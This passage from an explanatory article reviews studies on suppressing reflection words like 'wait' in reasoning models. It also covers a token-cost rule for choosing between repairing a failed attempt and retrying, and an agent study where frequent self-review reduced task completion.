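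Losses were more consistent in later tests. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested NoWait with six models on six mathematics and science tests. Average accuracy fell for every model, by 2.4 to 5.5 points, while the reasoning became 11% to 30% shorter. On AIME 2024, where Qwen3-32B had gained two points in the original paper, it dropped from 75.8% to 66.7%. On AIME 2025, it fell from 68.3% to 56.7% while using only 10.6% fewer tokens. The NoWait scores on AIME all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which suggests a single run, so each of these drops is uncertain. But all 12 AIME scores fell, which is hard to attribute to chance.

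Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a longer list of words in two distilled DeepSeek models and got mixed results. On AIME 2024, the smaller model fell from 15.1% to 10.1%, while the larger one rose from 21.6% to 23.4%. Both lost two or three points on GSM8K and improved slightly on two general reasoning tests. The 4,096-token limit may have favoured blocking the words, because a model that writes less is more likely to finish within the limit.

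Blocking words like "wait" doesn't necessarily stop a model from reflecting. Yu and colleagues found that the models could still check their work using different wording, and in an example from the NoWait paper, Qwen3-32B still tested its solution against the original equations. NoWait's shorter outputs therefore don't show that models can do without checking.

A more selective method blocks reflection words only when the model seems sure of its answer. In Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, the software asks for a tentative answer at the end of each paragraph and turns its average entropy into a certainty score C between 0 and 1. It then blocks the words with probability

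max(0, (C − 0.9)/0.1),

which is zero up to C = 0.9 and 50% at C = 0.95. Over four tests, this shortened Qwen3-8B's output by 29.3% while accuracy went from 75.3% to 75.9%. The output of the smaller Qwen3-4B became 38.1% shorter, but accuracy fell by two points. Each tentative answer also takes some computation, so the saving in the main output overstates the total saving.

### When the first attempt is worth keeping

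After a failure, a simple comparison shows whether to repair the attempt or make a new one. Let k be the chance that a repair works and c its cost in tokens, and let p be the chance that a fresh attempt works and C its cost. Repair gives more successes per token when

k/c > p/C.

Estimates of p have to come from problems the model has already failed at least once, since these are harder than average. If a fresh answer uses 1,000 tokens and works 20% of the time, a 1,500-token repair has to work more than 30% of the time. But if a fresh attempt at a long task uses 20,000 tokens, with the same 20% success rate, a 2,000-token repair has to work only more than 2% of the time. The rule covers one further try. Repeated repairs may keep failing for the same reason, as in the trick-question experiment described earlier.

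Feedback can raise the chance that a repair succeeds (k) without raising the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds (p). A programmer's explanation of why a program failed can help the model repair it, but it doesn't help if the model starts again from the original task alone. A developer can combine the two approaches by putting an explanation of the failure in the prompt for a new attempt, as Reflexion does.

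Starting again may also be impossible. An agent that has sent a message or changed a file can't undo this by sampling another answer, so it has to continue from the current state. Even then, frequent reflection can hurt performance. Yang, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress after every two turns while it carried out tasks in simulated apps. It completed 55 of 160 tasks, compared with 78 without the reviews, and the average cost rose from $0.020 to $0.030. They didn't test whether reviewing only after an error would have prevented the loss.
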